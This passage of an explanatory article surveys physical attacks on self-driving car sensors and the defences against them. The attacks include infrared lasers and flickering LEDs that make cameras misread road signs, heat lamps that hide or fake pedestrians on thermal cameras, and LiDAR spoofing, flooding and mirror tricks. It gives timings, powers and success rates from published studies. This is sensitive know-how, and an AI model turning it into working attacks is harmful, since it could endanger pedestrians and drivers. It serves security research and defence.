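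The group's remedy, Caracetamol, removes flare from each frame and passes it to a detector retrained on pictures with added emergency lights. The original detector runs alongside so that none of its detections are lost. Average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 with one detector and from 0.63 to 0.81 with another, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 with a third. Higher confidence in real vehicles is useful, but it does not show whether the retrained detectors also report more vehicles that do not exist.

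### What a bystander would see

People see nearly all of these lights, but the lights count as signals that escape human notice when someone nearby can still see the scene and has no reason to think that the camera is blinded.

In bright light the pupil narrows, but much of the eye's adjustment takes place in the retina, where each small area adapts to the light that falls on it. A person can therefore often make out a pedestrian beside a headlight when a camera with one exposure for the whole picture cannot. HDR gives cameras some of this ability by taking pictures one after another, a step that FLASH disrupts. Cameras do recover faster than eyes. The eye can take many minutes to regain its full sensitivity after strong glare at night, while the MobilEye recovered within a fraction of a second once the infrared lamp went off.

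A laser pointer aimed at a windscreen is easy to miss from the side, because most of the beam is invisible in clean air. Zhou and colleagues say their projector beams are also easy to miss by day, but admit that people can see them at night, when the attack has its longest range. People can also see the light from FLASH, which needs darkness and a lamp pointed at the camera from a few metres away. The pulses are too fast for most people to see as flicker, so a passer-by would probably notice an annoying but steady light, with no sign that the camera's picture had gone dark.

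Flashing emergency lights lowered the detectors' confidence that a vehicle was there. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist who was not involved in the Ben-Gurion work, compared the effect to a person being briefly blinded by the flashers. But even a half-blinded driver knows that flashing red and blue lights mean a vehicle is there.

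## Infrared and flickering light that only cameras register

Cameras record near-infrared light, which the eye barely detects, and light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Either can put marks on a road sign in the camera's picture while the sign looks normal to people in the street. Thermal cameras, which form an image from heat, have a similar weakness because an object can be hot without glowing.

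### Why cameras record infrared light

A camera's pixels respond to near-infrared light (roughly 780 to 1,000 nanometres) as they do to visible light, and they cannot distinguish between wavelengths. The camera captures colour through a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, but these filters let some infrared through. The camera therefore records infrared as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

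Most cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared and keeps the colours natural. Some vehicle cameras omit it because the extra light helps at night. Manufacturers rarely publish such details, so it is hard to find out how many do this. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) write in *Invisible Reflections* that, as far as they know, the Tesla Model 3's cameras have no infrared filter.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, tested infrared lamps on a Model 3 and on a commercial self-driving platform. The lamps made false traffic lights and objects appear in the camera images. They also caused errors in the software that maps the surroundings and locates the car. This software tracks distinctive points from one image to the next, and it can mistake the magenta spots produced by the infrared light for such points.

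The attack needs a strong lamp (30 watts at 12 metres, according to Sato and colleagues), and the attacker has to keep it pointed at the camera of a car that is probably moving.

### An infrared spot on a road sign

Sato and colleagues avoided both problems by pointing an infrared laser at a road sign, which stays still. In their outdoor tests, the beam made a round spot that covered 7 to 17% of the sign. They used simulated pictures to choose a spot size, position and brightness that would make a neural network fail. An attack counted as a success if the network mislabeled the sign or missed it, so the attacker does not choose what the car reads.

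Indoors, from three metres away, the spot worked against every network in the main test, on both stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Spots in random places rarely worked on the stop sign but often worked on the speed limit sign. In a separate test on a speed limit sign, the laser succeeded every time from up to 25 metres with 26 milliwatts, roughly a thousandth of the power of the 2021 lamp. Beyond that distance, the beam spread too much and the attack failed.

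The group then drove a car towards the signs from 12 metres away, at 5 to 13 kilometres an hour. At night, the networks failed on the stop sign in 85 to 100% of frames and on the speed limit sign in at least 99%. By day, the figures were 80 to 100% for the stop sign and 100% for the speed limit sign.

"Day" here means 982 lux, whereas direct sunlight on a sign usually exceeds 100,000 lux. Even in this dim daylight, the group moved the laser closer to the sign, from 3 metres to 1.5, to get enough power onto it within their safety limits. They expect strong sunshine to require a laser of more than 500 milliwatts, which they considered too dangerous to test.

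The driving tests also mostly used classifiers, networks that name a sign after another program has found it. Detectors that find and name the sign in one step were sometimes harder to fool. For one such detector, YOLOv3, the group designed a spot for a camera six metres from a stop sign. The spot fooled it every time at six metres but never at four, five or seven. An approaching car passes through all of these distances, so this detector would probably recognise the sign at some point. One of the study's two automotive cameras also had an infrared filter, which the researchers removed.

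The main laser had a wavelength of 780 nanometres, at the edge of the visible range, so someone close to the sign might notice a faint red spot at night. Lasers of 830 and 980 nanometres, which are harder to see, also worked indoors.

Later work gives the attacker more control. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that can aim to make a system mistake a sign for a particular other one, and reports success rates averaging over 90% in almost all tested camera positions. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses a fast-spinning infrared display whose lights trace a pattern that the attacker can change or switch on at a chosen moment. People cannot see the pattern, but they might notice the spinning device.

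### Filtering infrared or detecting it

A filter that blocks infrared stops these attacks, but it also removes light that the car's camera uses at night, which is why the manufacturer left it out. The alternative is to detect the infrared in the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed software that checks whether a traffic light has a reflection on the road, as a real one does. This check does not work for road signs, which produce no light of their own.

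Sato and colleagues instead looked for speckle, the grainy pattern of bright and dark dots that forms when laser light bounces off a rough surface and the reflected waves interfere. Their software searches the sign for areas that have both speckle and one of the false colours. By day it caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal signs. At night it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 6.7%, or about one sign in 15, which would be a nuisance when driving. The method would probably also miss infrared from ordinary lamps, which produces little speckle.

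The researchers also tested PatchCleanser, a general defence against adversarial patches. It covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the network's classification stays the same. This works for a photograph of a dog, which is still recognisable with one leg covered, but covering one digit of a speed limit removes information needed to read the sign. In simulations, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy from 95% to 82% on normal signs and from 29% to 4% on attacked ones.

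Comparing the camera with another sensor could expose an object that exists only in infrared, unless the attacker fools both sensors. Khan and colleagues digitally simulated an attacker who combines an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals, and both sensors detected the same phantom object. It is unclear how hard it would be to coordinate the laser and the false signals on a real road.

### How a flickering light leaves stripes

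Most camera chips use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another, usually from top to bottom. If a light switches on or off partway through, some rows record it as on and others as off.

Suppose a camera starts recording each row 15 microseconds after the one above it, and a lamp flashes 1,000 times a second. Each flash cycle lasts 1,000 microseconds, so the pattern repeats every 1,000/15 ≈ 67 rows. If the lamp is on for half of each cycle, the picture has alternating bright and dark bands, each about 33 rows high. People see a steady light because the flashes are too fast for them to notice.

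The bands are clear only if the exposure is short. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, write the share of the lamp's full light that reaches row v as

g(v) = (1/t_exp) · ∫ f(t) dt, from t = v·t_ro to t = v·t_ro + t_exp

where f(t) is the lamp's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, t_ro the delay between rows and t_exp the exposure time. In other words, each row records the lamp's average brightness while that row is exposed. With an exposure of 100 microseconds, most rows in the example catch the lamp either fully on or fully off. With an exposure of 10.5 milliseconds, every row collects between 5 and 5.5 milliseconds of lamplight, so the brightest rows are only 10% brighter than the darkest. At exactly 10 milliseconds, all rows collect the same amount and the bands disappear.

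### From single pictures to a moving car

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this effect to fool a neural network that labels everyday objects. They lit objects with LEDs and computed a flicker whose stripes would push the network towards a label of their choice. The network gave that label up to 84% of the time.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, shone a laser into the camera lens. They recorded the resulting stripes with two cameras and added them to existing video collections to test two object detectors. One detector missed up to 75% of the objects. Guo and colleagues report that such stripes noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists in a driving simulator.

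Rolling Colors, an attack from 2022, targeted the software that cars use to recognise the colour of traffic lights. Its laser put a stripe of a single colour across the traffic light in the camera's picture, which interfered with the recognition. The attacker has to time the laser to the camera's frames and keep it aimed at the camera lens as the car approaches.

GhostStripe, an attack that Guo and colleagues built in 2024, uses LEDs to light up a road sign, so the attacker doesn't have to aim at the car. It was designed to make the car misread the sign the same way in frame after frame. This is more dangerous than inconsistent misreadings because a car takes about 30 pictures a second and may ignore one odd reading. If the network reads "stop", then "yield", then "speed limit", the software could detect a fault and slow down or hand over to the driver.

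One reason the reading changes is that the stripes drift if the flicker pattern does not repeat at exactly the camera's frame rate. The camera in the study started a new row every 30 microseconds, so a mismatch of 0.3 milliseconds would move the stripes by 10 rows per frame, or 300 rows a second. GhostStripe therefore adds a pause after each pattern to match the frame rate.

The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches. If H is the sign's height, Z its distance, f the focal length of the lens, h the height of the camera chip and R the number of rows on it, the sign covers

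N = (f·H/Z)·(R/h)

rows. For this camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 94 rows at 32 metres and 300 rows at 10 metres. GhostStripe measures the car's distance from the roadside and stretches the pattern to fit.

The first version, GhostStripe1, keeps the stripes still but cannot control where on the sign they fall, so the attacker does not know which wrong sign the car will read. GhostStripe2 lets the attacker choose which wrong sign the car reads, but it needs a sensor on the power cable of the car's camera to detect when each picture starts. Someone, such as a dishonest mechanic, has to attach the sensor beforehand.

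Guo and colleagues tested both on a real road with a stop sign, driving at about 10 kilometres an hour in daylight under partly cloudy skies. The camera is part of the reference hardware for Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The table gives average shares of frames, except where it gives a minimum.

| Light on the sign | Sign misread | Misread as the same wrong sign |
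|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Earlier LED method, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 73.4–81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% in every run | 82.4–83.2% |

The paper's headline success rates, up to 94% of frames for GhostStripe1 and up to 97% for GhostStripe2, come from the best runs. GhostStripe2's averages are still high enough that software combining the readings from a second or two would probably misidentify the sign. Speeds of 20 and 30 kilometres an hour made no noticeable difference.

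Some signs were harder to attack. In stationary tests where the attacker could only query the network, GhostStripe1 never caused a "yield" sign to be misread, probably because of the sign's unusual triangular shape. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded in 54.8% of frames.

The exposure also has to be below about 1/500 of a second for the attack to work over the whole approach. At 1/250 of a second, GhostStripe2 did not produce the chosen sign at any distance. In that time the camera starts about 133 rows, more than the distant sign covers, so every row of the sign records nearly the same mixture of light. Guo and colleagues argue that self-driving cars need short exposures anyway, to avoid motion blur. Short exposures are easy in daylight, but the LEDs then supply a smaller share of the light, and the attack weakened as the surroundings got brighter. At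 night the LEDs supply a larger share, but cameras tend to use longer exposures.

The group trained the sign-reading network themselves and did not test how a car would respond to its mistakes. They knew of no public driving software that acted on signs read by a camera. They also did not test whether people find the lamp suspicious. The flicker within each pattern is too fast to notice, but the pattern repeats with every frame, about 30 times a second. Many people could see that repetition if the lamp went dark between patterns. For GhostStripe1, the group suggests filling the gaps with more of the same signal.

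### Preventing the stripes

A global shutter prevents the stripes by exposing all the rows at the same time, though a flickering lamp can still make the whole picture brighter or darker. Exposing the rows in random order instead scatters each stripe into thin lines across the picture. Guo and colleagues warn that both changes would make the camera more expensive.

Longer exposures need no new hardware, but they blur moving objects and do not fully stop the attack. Even at 1/250 of a second, the network often misclassified the sign at close range, though not as the sign the attacker wanted. Varying the exposure at random would probably not help much if every exposure were short, because GhostStripe2 still worked when the exposure differed considerably from the one it was designed for.

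Software could also check pictures for stripes, which always run along the camera's rows. But a simple check might miss them, because Köhler and colleagues found that their stripes looked less abnormal than ordinary blinding on several statistical measures.

A second camera with a different lens or exposure would record different stripes, so its reading would often disagree with the first camera's. This helps only if the car acts on the disagreement. For traffic lights, Apollo prioritizes its telephoto camera and uses the wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera. A detailed map of every sign would also reveal the error, but not at roadworks, where the signs are new.

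### Hiding a pedestrian from a thermal camera

Everything warm gives off infrared radiation with much longer wavelengths than the light from these lamps and lasers. Thermal cameras measure it at wavelengths of 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the cameras' lenses are made from materials such as germanium. According to the University of Florida (2026), thermal cameras work at night and in fog, smoke and rain, where normal cameras fail. Several self-driving companies, including Zoox and Nuro, have fitted thermal cameras to vehicles.

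Early attacks relied on what a person wore or carried. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, hid people from a detector with a board of small light bulbs. According to the survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), such boards reduced the detector's average precision, a common measure of accuracy, by 34.5% in recorded video. This is mainly useful for avoiding security cameras, since most people want cars to detect them.

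Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Heat is On* that an attacker can hide somebody else by placing a small ceramic heat lamp, of the kind used to warm reptile tanks, in the camera's view. The lamp gives off no visible light, and people more than about a metre away do not feel its heat.

The lamp exploits the way the camera adjusts contrast. A thermal camera measures thousands of levels of heat but has to squeeze them into 256 levels of brightness. The simplest way is to scale everything between the coldest and hottest points:

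brightness = α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I is the pixel's original value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the picture, and α is a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose the values run from 6,000 to 7,500, with the road at 6,500 and a pedestrian at 7,250. If α is 1, the road comes out at 85 and the pedestrian at 212. A lamp at 14,000 changes these to 16 and 40, which makes the pedestrian almost impossible to distinguish from the road. The lamp can be anywhere, because the scaling applies to the whole picture.

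Better cameras use a method called plateau equalisation, which caps the influence of the most common heat levels and gives more contrast to the rest. But if no level is common enough to reach the cap, the method behaves like the simple scaling. With a typical cap, this happened with 19%, 35% and 61% of the pictures in three public collections.

The group tested three thermal cameras with three detectors. At night, with the lamp off, the detectors found a pedestrian crossing 5 to 12 metres away at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian in every picture from two of the cameras. They still found the pedestrian up to 46% of the time with the third camera, which uses a secret method of adjusting contrast. Daylight made little difference. In tests from a car driving at 40 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian next to the lamp, the detectors missed the pedestrian 93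 to 100% of the time with the first two cameras and 43 to 78% with the third.

For the FLIR Boson, one of the first two cameras, the researchers set the cap high enough to trigger the fault. Its 100% figure therefore applies to susceptible scenes and does not measure how often they occur.

Adding an ordinary camera did not solve the problem. The group tested two networks that combine thermal and ordinary pictures, simulating the lamp's effect in the thermal pictures and leaving the ordinary ones unchanged. Average precision for pedestrians, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0.94 or higher and fell by 0.80 in one network and 0.31 in the other. The pedestrian was still in the ordinary picture, but the networks had learned to rely on the thermal one.

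### False pedestrians made of heat

A heat lamp can also create a pedestrian who is not there, and the false image can remain after the lamp has gone. The pixels of a thermal camera drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the camera calculates a new correction for each pixel from its recent readings. Bhupathiraju and colleagues model this as a moving average:

new average = ω · (latest reading) + (1 − ω) · (old average)

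For one camera, ω, the weight of each update in the running average, is estimated at about 0.2. If a lamp stays in view for five updates, it accounts for 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the average. The camera treats this heat as an error and subtracts it. It keeps subtracting it after the lamp is out of view, leaving a dark, lamp-shaped patch in the image until the next correction, often minutes later.

The researchers covered the lamp with foil so that its heat formed a human shape. At night, five seconds of exposure were enough to leave a false pedestrian on the most sensitive camera. The patch is part of the camera's correction, so it stays in the image as the car moves. Over 500 metres at 40 kilometres an hour, the detectors reported a pedestrian at least 91.8% of the time with that camera, and at least 83.6% and 55.1% with the other two.

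The difficult part of the attack is exposing the camera to the lamp. The lamp was only half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the Boson, which needed a minute of exposure at night. The researchers suggest an attacker could hide a lamp in the vehicle in front or beside a traffic light. A larger heat source would work from further away but would be harder to hide.

Lens flare can immediately produce a false pedestrian in a thermal camera's picture. The reflection appears on the opposite side of the picture's centre from the source, as it did with the lights that confused a drone's stereo camera. In an ordinary camera, the reflection usually takes the shape of the lens opening, but in a thermal camera it keeps the shape of the source, so a person-shaped lamp produces a person-shaped reflection.

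With the Boson stationary two metres from the lamp, all three detectors reported the ghost every time. When the camera moved towards the lamp at 2.5 kilometres an hour, detection rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24%. The researchers set the Boson's cap low for this test because the fault that hides pedestrians also makes ghosts fainter. An attacker therefore cannot expect to both hide pedestrians and create ghosts effectively in the same scene.

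### Correcting the thermal image

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a software change for each of the three faults. One keeps pedestrians visible by making the camera ignore isolated spikes of extreme heat when it adjusts the contrast. With this change, one detector found a pedestrian next to the lamp in 96.3% of pictures at 20 metres and in all of them at 10 metres or less.

To prevent lasting patches, the camera stops updating a pixel's correction if the correction has risen for too many frames in a row. In a test, this removed the false pedestrian, and a real person who stood in front of the camera for five minutes could still be detected. But the frame count restarts whenever the correction falls, so a lamp whose heat varied might get around this defense.

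Darkening the area of the picture opposite any very hot spot removed every ghost in the test. The researchers point out that human bodies are too cool to trigger the darkening. However, an exhaust pipe may be hot enough, and the camera would then darken whatever is opposite the pipe, even a real pedestrian.

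## False laser echoes that add or remove obstacles

While a LiDAR's receiver is open, it treats almost any light of the right wavelength as an echo of the LiDAR's own laser pulse. An attacker can therefore make the sensor detect an obstacle on an empty road by sending a pulse at the right moment, or hide a real obstacle by sending many pulses.

These false echoes are in-band signals, but LiDAR is also vulnerable to out-of-band signals. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference from within 4 metres hid a chosen target from a LiDAR on a slowly moving vehicle, with a success rate above 80%.

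### How a delayed pulse moves a point

As explained earlier, a LiDAR calculates distance from the speed of light, c, and the time between a pulse and its echo, Δt:

d = c·Δt/2

An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) late therefore puts the point 15 metres too far away.

The simplest attack is a relay, in which a device receives the LiDAR's pulse and sends back a copy after a delay. The copy cannot arrive sooner than a real echo from the device would, so the false point never appears closer than the attacker. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that this makes a relay a weak attack, because the attacker is a more threatening obstacle than the false one.

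To fake a point closer to the LiDAR than the attacker is, the attacker has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse reaches them. If the attacker is at distance s from the LiDAR and wants a point at distance l, the attack pulse must leave (2l − s)/c after the LiDAR fires, where c is the speed of light. An attacker 30 metres away who wants a point at 10 metres must therefore fire 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does. This is possible only if the attacker can predict the next pulse. The Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most of the early experiments, fires on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects one pulse can calculate when the next will come.

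People nearby cannot see the attack laser. It has to use the same wavelength as the LiDAR, which for most automotive models is 905 nanometres, in the infrared. As Shin and colleagues note, manufacturers chose infrared to protect people's eyes and avoid distracting drivers, and the choice also hides the attack. Invisible light can still injure the eye, so people who might be exposed to the attack laser in later road tests wore protective goggles.

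### From ten false points to a whole car

In 2015, Petit and colleagues attacked an ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR that scans in four layers and can track up to 65 objects. Using equipment that cost less than $60, they recorded its pulses and sent them back late. The LiDAR detected a nonexistent wall, and then several copies of it, all further away than the attacker. TechSpot reported at the time that such an attack could fool cars from up to 330 feet (100 metres) away. Ten years later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, listed the 2015 experiment's range as one metre.

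Shin and colleagues were the first to create false points that appeared closer to the sensor than the attacker was. They did this by exploiting the predictable firing schedule of a VLP-16 lidar. They created only about ten such points, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues found a way around this in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They could create about 60 false points, and they computed an arrangement that a neural network would mistake for a vehicle. This was a white-box attack, because the computation required knowledge of the network. Sun and colleagues achieved a black-box version in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), with about 200 false points arranged like part of a vehicle's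 surface.

Both attacks assumed that an attacker could put each point exactly where the computation required, which nobody had demonstrated. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested this in 2023 with better optics and electronics. From up to 10 metres away, they created more than 6,000 points on a VLP-16 and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car and no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector.

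### Making real obstacles disappear

Hiding a real obstacle can make a car hit somebody, whereas a false obstacle makes it brake for nothing. Shin and colleagues removed points by saturation, shining a strong infrared light into the LiDAR until it could no longer detect its own echoes. A spinning LiDAR receives light from only one direction at a time, so the attack blinds it only in a fan-shaped area around the attacker. The group found that this area is wider than it should be, because LiDAR receivers accept light from much wider angles than they need to. The VLP-16's receiver needs to accept light from an angle of only about 0.005 degrees.

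Light that hit the VLP-16's curved glass cover from the side also produced false points in other directions, probably through refraction or reflection. An attacker in the next lane might therefore be able to put points directly in front of the victim. But the demonstrated removal hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds.

*You Can't See Me* (2022), by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, exploits a filter found in most LiDARs. Measurements at very short range are unreliable, so the LiDAR discards any point closer than a set minimum. The attacker sends early echoes that make a pedestrian's points appear closer than this minimum, and the LiDAR deletes them. The attack removed about 4,000 points, and it also worked from up to 10 metres away against a vehicle moving at up to 5 kilometres an hour. PLA-LiDAR (2023), by Jin and others, worked from up to 15 metres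 away and could both add and remove objects, but the attacker had to aim by hand.

These attacks depend on predicting the LiDAR's pulses. In a 2023 study, Sato and colleagues introduced high-frequency removal, a cruder attack that works without this prediction. The attacker sends pulses at the LiDAR more frequently than it sends its own, so that at least one arrives during every measurement. If the attack pulses are a time T apart, the false point lands at a random distance between zero and c·T/2, where c is the speed of light. With pulses 400 nanoseconds apart, it could be anywhere up to 60 metres away. An object's points scatter at random along the laser's path, and the detector no longer finds anything there. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from the detector's output for more than ten seconds.

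### What newer LiDARs resist

LiDARs on the same street can pick up one another's pulses. Newer models have two features that are meant to prevent this interference and that also hinder attackers.

One defence is to vary the moment at which the LiDAR fires slightly and at random, so that an attacker who relies on a schedule will be early or late. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, so points meant to form the shape of a car end up scattered. Among the five LiDARs with this feature that Sato and colleagues measured in 2023, the typical error ranged from 1.5 metres on the RoboSense Helios to 110 metres on the Leddar Pixell.

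The other feature is pulse fingerprinting. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to accept an echo only if its pulses are separated by the same gap. Random attack pulses sometimes match by chance, but the group could create only 113 false points on this sensor.

The group could draw a shape of their choice on only one of the seven LiDARs, the VLP-16. Even the VLP-32c, an older relative, fires two lasers at once, so false points on it come in pairs at the same distance. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing LiDAR software, still models an attacker who can inject thousands of synchronised points, so its injection tests are most relevant to cars with older sensors.

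Whether a smeared shape still fools the software depends on the detector. The 2023 study simulated false cars up to 14 metres ahead. Five detectors reported the false car in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16 to 34% on average with it. But for one detector design, changing only the training data made the average range from 10 to 100%. The version that always reported the false car could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, which also made it one of the hardest to hide a real car from. A manufacturer that tunes a detector against one attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

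Fingerprinting, by contrast, hardly reduced the success of false cars in the simulations, because a hundred points are enough for many detectors to register a car. But it worked well against removal, because it left most of a real car's points in place. In simulated drives at 40 kilometres an hour towards another car, the vehicle with an XT32 never crashed in ten trials, wherever the flooding began. With a Helios, which has only random timing, it crashed in all ten trials when the flooding began 17 metres or more from the other car.

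### Tests at 60 kilometres an hour

By 2024, attackers could still hide objects from many new LiDARs, but apparently not from those with fingerprinting, and nobody had attacked a vehicle moving faster than 5 kilometres an hour. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at least partly overcame both limits.

The attacker's laser has to stay on a sensor a few centimetres wide, and an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Earlier systems used an ordinary camera to find the LiDAR, which in the group's tests worked at 5 metres but not at 10. The new system used an infrared camera, in which the LiDAR shows up as a bright spot because it has to emit infrared light all the time. A motorised laser can then follow it from 110 metres away.

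On a private road, a person drove a car with a Livox Horizon, a LiDAR with random timing, past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 kilometres an hour, flooding hid the pedestrian in every frame at 30 to 70 metres and in 96% of frames at 20 to 30 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian at least 89% of the time between 20 and 60 metres, so poor detection alone does not explain the failures. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the time to react, so it could not stop in time if it first detected the pedestrian any closer than that. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

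To defeat fingerprinting, the group needed attack pulses that came closer together. If the LiDAR tolerates an error of Tα in the gap between its two pulses, and the attack pulses are TA apart, the chance of a match is roughly

min(1, Tα/TA)

With a tolerance of 40 nanoseconds, attack pulses 400 nanoseconds apart make a tenth of the measurements fail, and pulses 40 nanoseconds apart make all of them fail. Firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses until the real echo is stronger. In the new attack, the laser therefore fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and cools for the rest of each turn. The attacker needs to know roughly the LiDAR's scanning pattern, but not the exact time of each pulse.

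In stationary tests, this attack removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinted model, the Hesai AT128. It also hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The simulated vehicle that never crashed under plain flooding was not safe from this attack.

The road test with the AT128 is less convincing. At 60 kilometres an hour, the detector missed the pedestrian in 100% of frames at 40 to 50 metres, compared with 30% without the attack. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed 50% of the time with the attack and 51% without it, so the attack had no measurable effect at the distance that matters most for braking. Sato and colleagues say their equipment often failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not fire.

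| LiDAR | Protection | Could attackers draw a chosen shape? | Could attackers hide real objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | Yes | Yes, at up to 5 km/h |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | Roughly, with points in pairs | Yes, at 5 km/h |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | No | Yes, in simulated driving |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | No | Yes, at up to 60 km/h |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | No | Unclear, because the attack laser had the wrong wavelength |
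| Livox Mid-360 | Fingerprinting | Not tested | Removed all points in the target area when stationary, even with plain flooding |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | No | Yes, when stationary, but only with the newer attack |
| Hesai AT128 | Fingerprinting | Not tested | Yes, when stationary; at 60 km/h, only beyond about 30 m |

The group also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used Autoware, an open-source driving system, and an older sensor, the VLP-32c. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but with the attack it drove into it at up to 5 kilometres an hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres an hour, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there. A person drove the car in the high-speed tests, so nobody has shown a self-driving vehicle crashing at 60 kilometres an hour because of such an attack.

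The road was also straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR. They did not test private models such as Waymo's, which may have other protections. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 2025 results weaken the claim about aim, and flooding does not need tight timing, but the attacker still has to keep a beam on the LiDAR for several seconds.

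### Mirrors, false shadows and tape

Fingerprinting checks whether a pulse came from the LiDAR itself, so it does not detect a mirror attack, which reflects the LiDAR's own pulses. If a mirror 10 metres ahead reflects the laser towards a wall 5 metres to the side, the light returns by the same path and the LiDAR records a point 15 metres straight ahead, where the wall's mirror image would be. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), larger mirrors produced denser clusters of these points that looked more like a solid object. The mirror's tilt affected where the clusters appeared and how long they lasted as the vehicle approached.

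Mirrors can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Some vehicles track their movement by matching each point cloud to the one before. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) disrupts this matching with injected laser pulses, but according to the paper, newer LiDARs may limit the attack. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses a moving mirror instead, and its experiments include a LiDAR with fingerprinting.

Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, used a mirror to remove points rather than add them. They laid a reflective sheet flat on the road to deflect the laser away from the LiDAR. This left a gap in the point cloud similar to the one behind a real car, which blocks the laser. They chose the sheet's size and shape so that a detector would treat the gap as a sign of a car.

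This works because some detectors learn from examples of cars that the LiDAR barely registered. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, people labelled cars that they could see in the camera pictures, even if the LiDAR had recorded little or nothing there. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no LiDAR points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to report a car where there is almost nothing but a shadow.

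In physical tests, one detector detected the false car 100% of the time at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. A second detected it 98% of the time at 10 metres. All the detectors were trained on KITTI, so a car whose detector was trained on other data might not react. A driver would probably see the sheet but have no reason to think that a car would stop for it. The attacker can leave the sheet on the road and does not have to follow a moving car with a laser.

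In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack. It requires even less aiming, but the attacker has to touch the car to stick a special tape over the LiDAR or camera (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Both sensors can be reached from outside the car, and Laskov doubts that many owners check them for tape. A laser leaves nothing behind, but anyone who did check for tape would have a good chance of finding it.

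### What the protections leave open

Random pulse timing is the protection with the fewest drawbacks. It has little effect on speed and none on range or eye safety, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs. It prevents attackers from drawing precise shapes, but not from flooding the sensor. It probably won't stop a relay either, because a relay sends its signal only after receiving each pulse. However, a relay can only create points farther away than the attacker.

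A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of it, and the LiDAR's range falls to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value. Four pulses would halve the range. A wavelength safer for the eye, such as 1,550 nanometres, would allow more power. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that marks its pulses in two ways, using values it picks at random for every shot. The chip is meant to work even if the attacker knows the design.

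Software might also recover the scene during an attack. A LiDAR normally reports only the time of an echo, but the full record of the incoming light may still contain the real echo among the false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses a neural network to rebuild the point cloud from this record. This requires the sensor to store far more data than usual.

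Another kind of defence checks whether the point cloud is physically possible. A real car blocks the laser, so there should be no points behind it. If there are, the car is probably fake. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) uses this check. On KITTI data, it identified suspicious shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took an average of at most 0.021 seconds per object.

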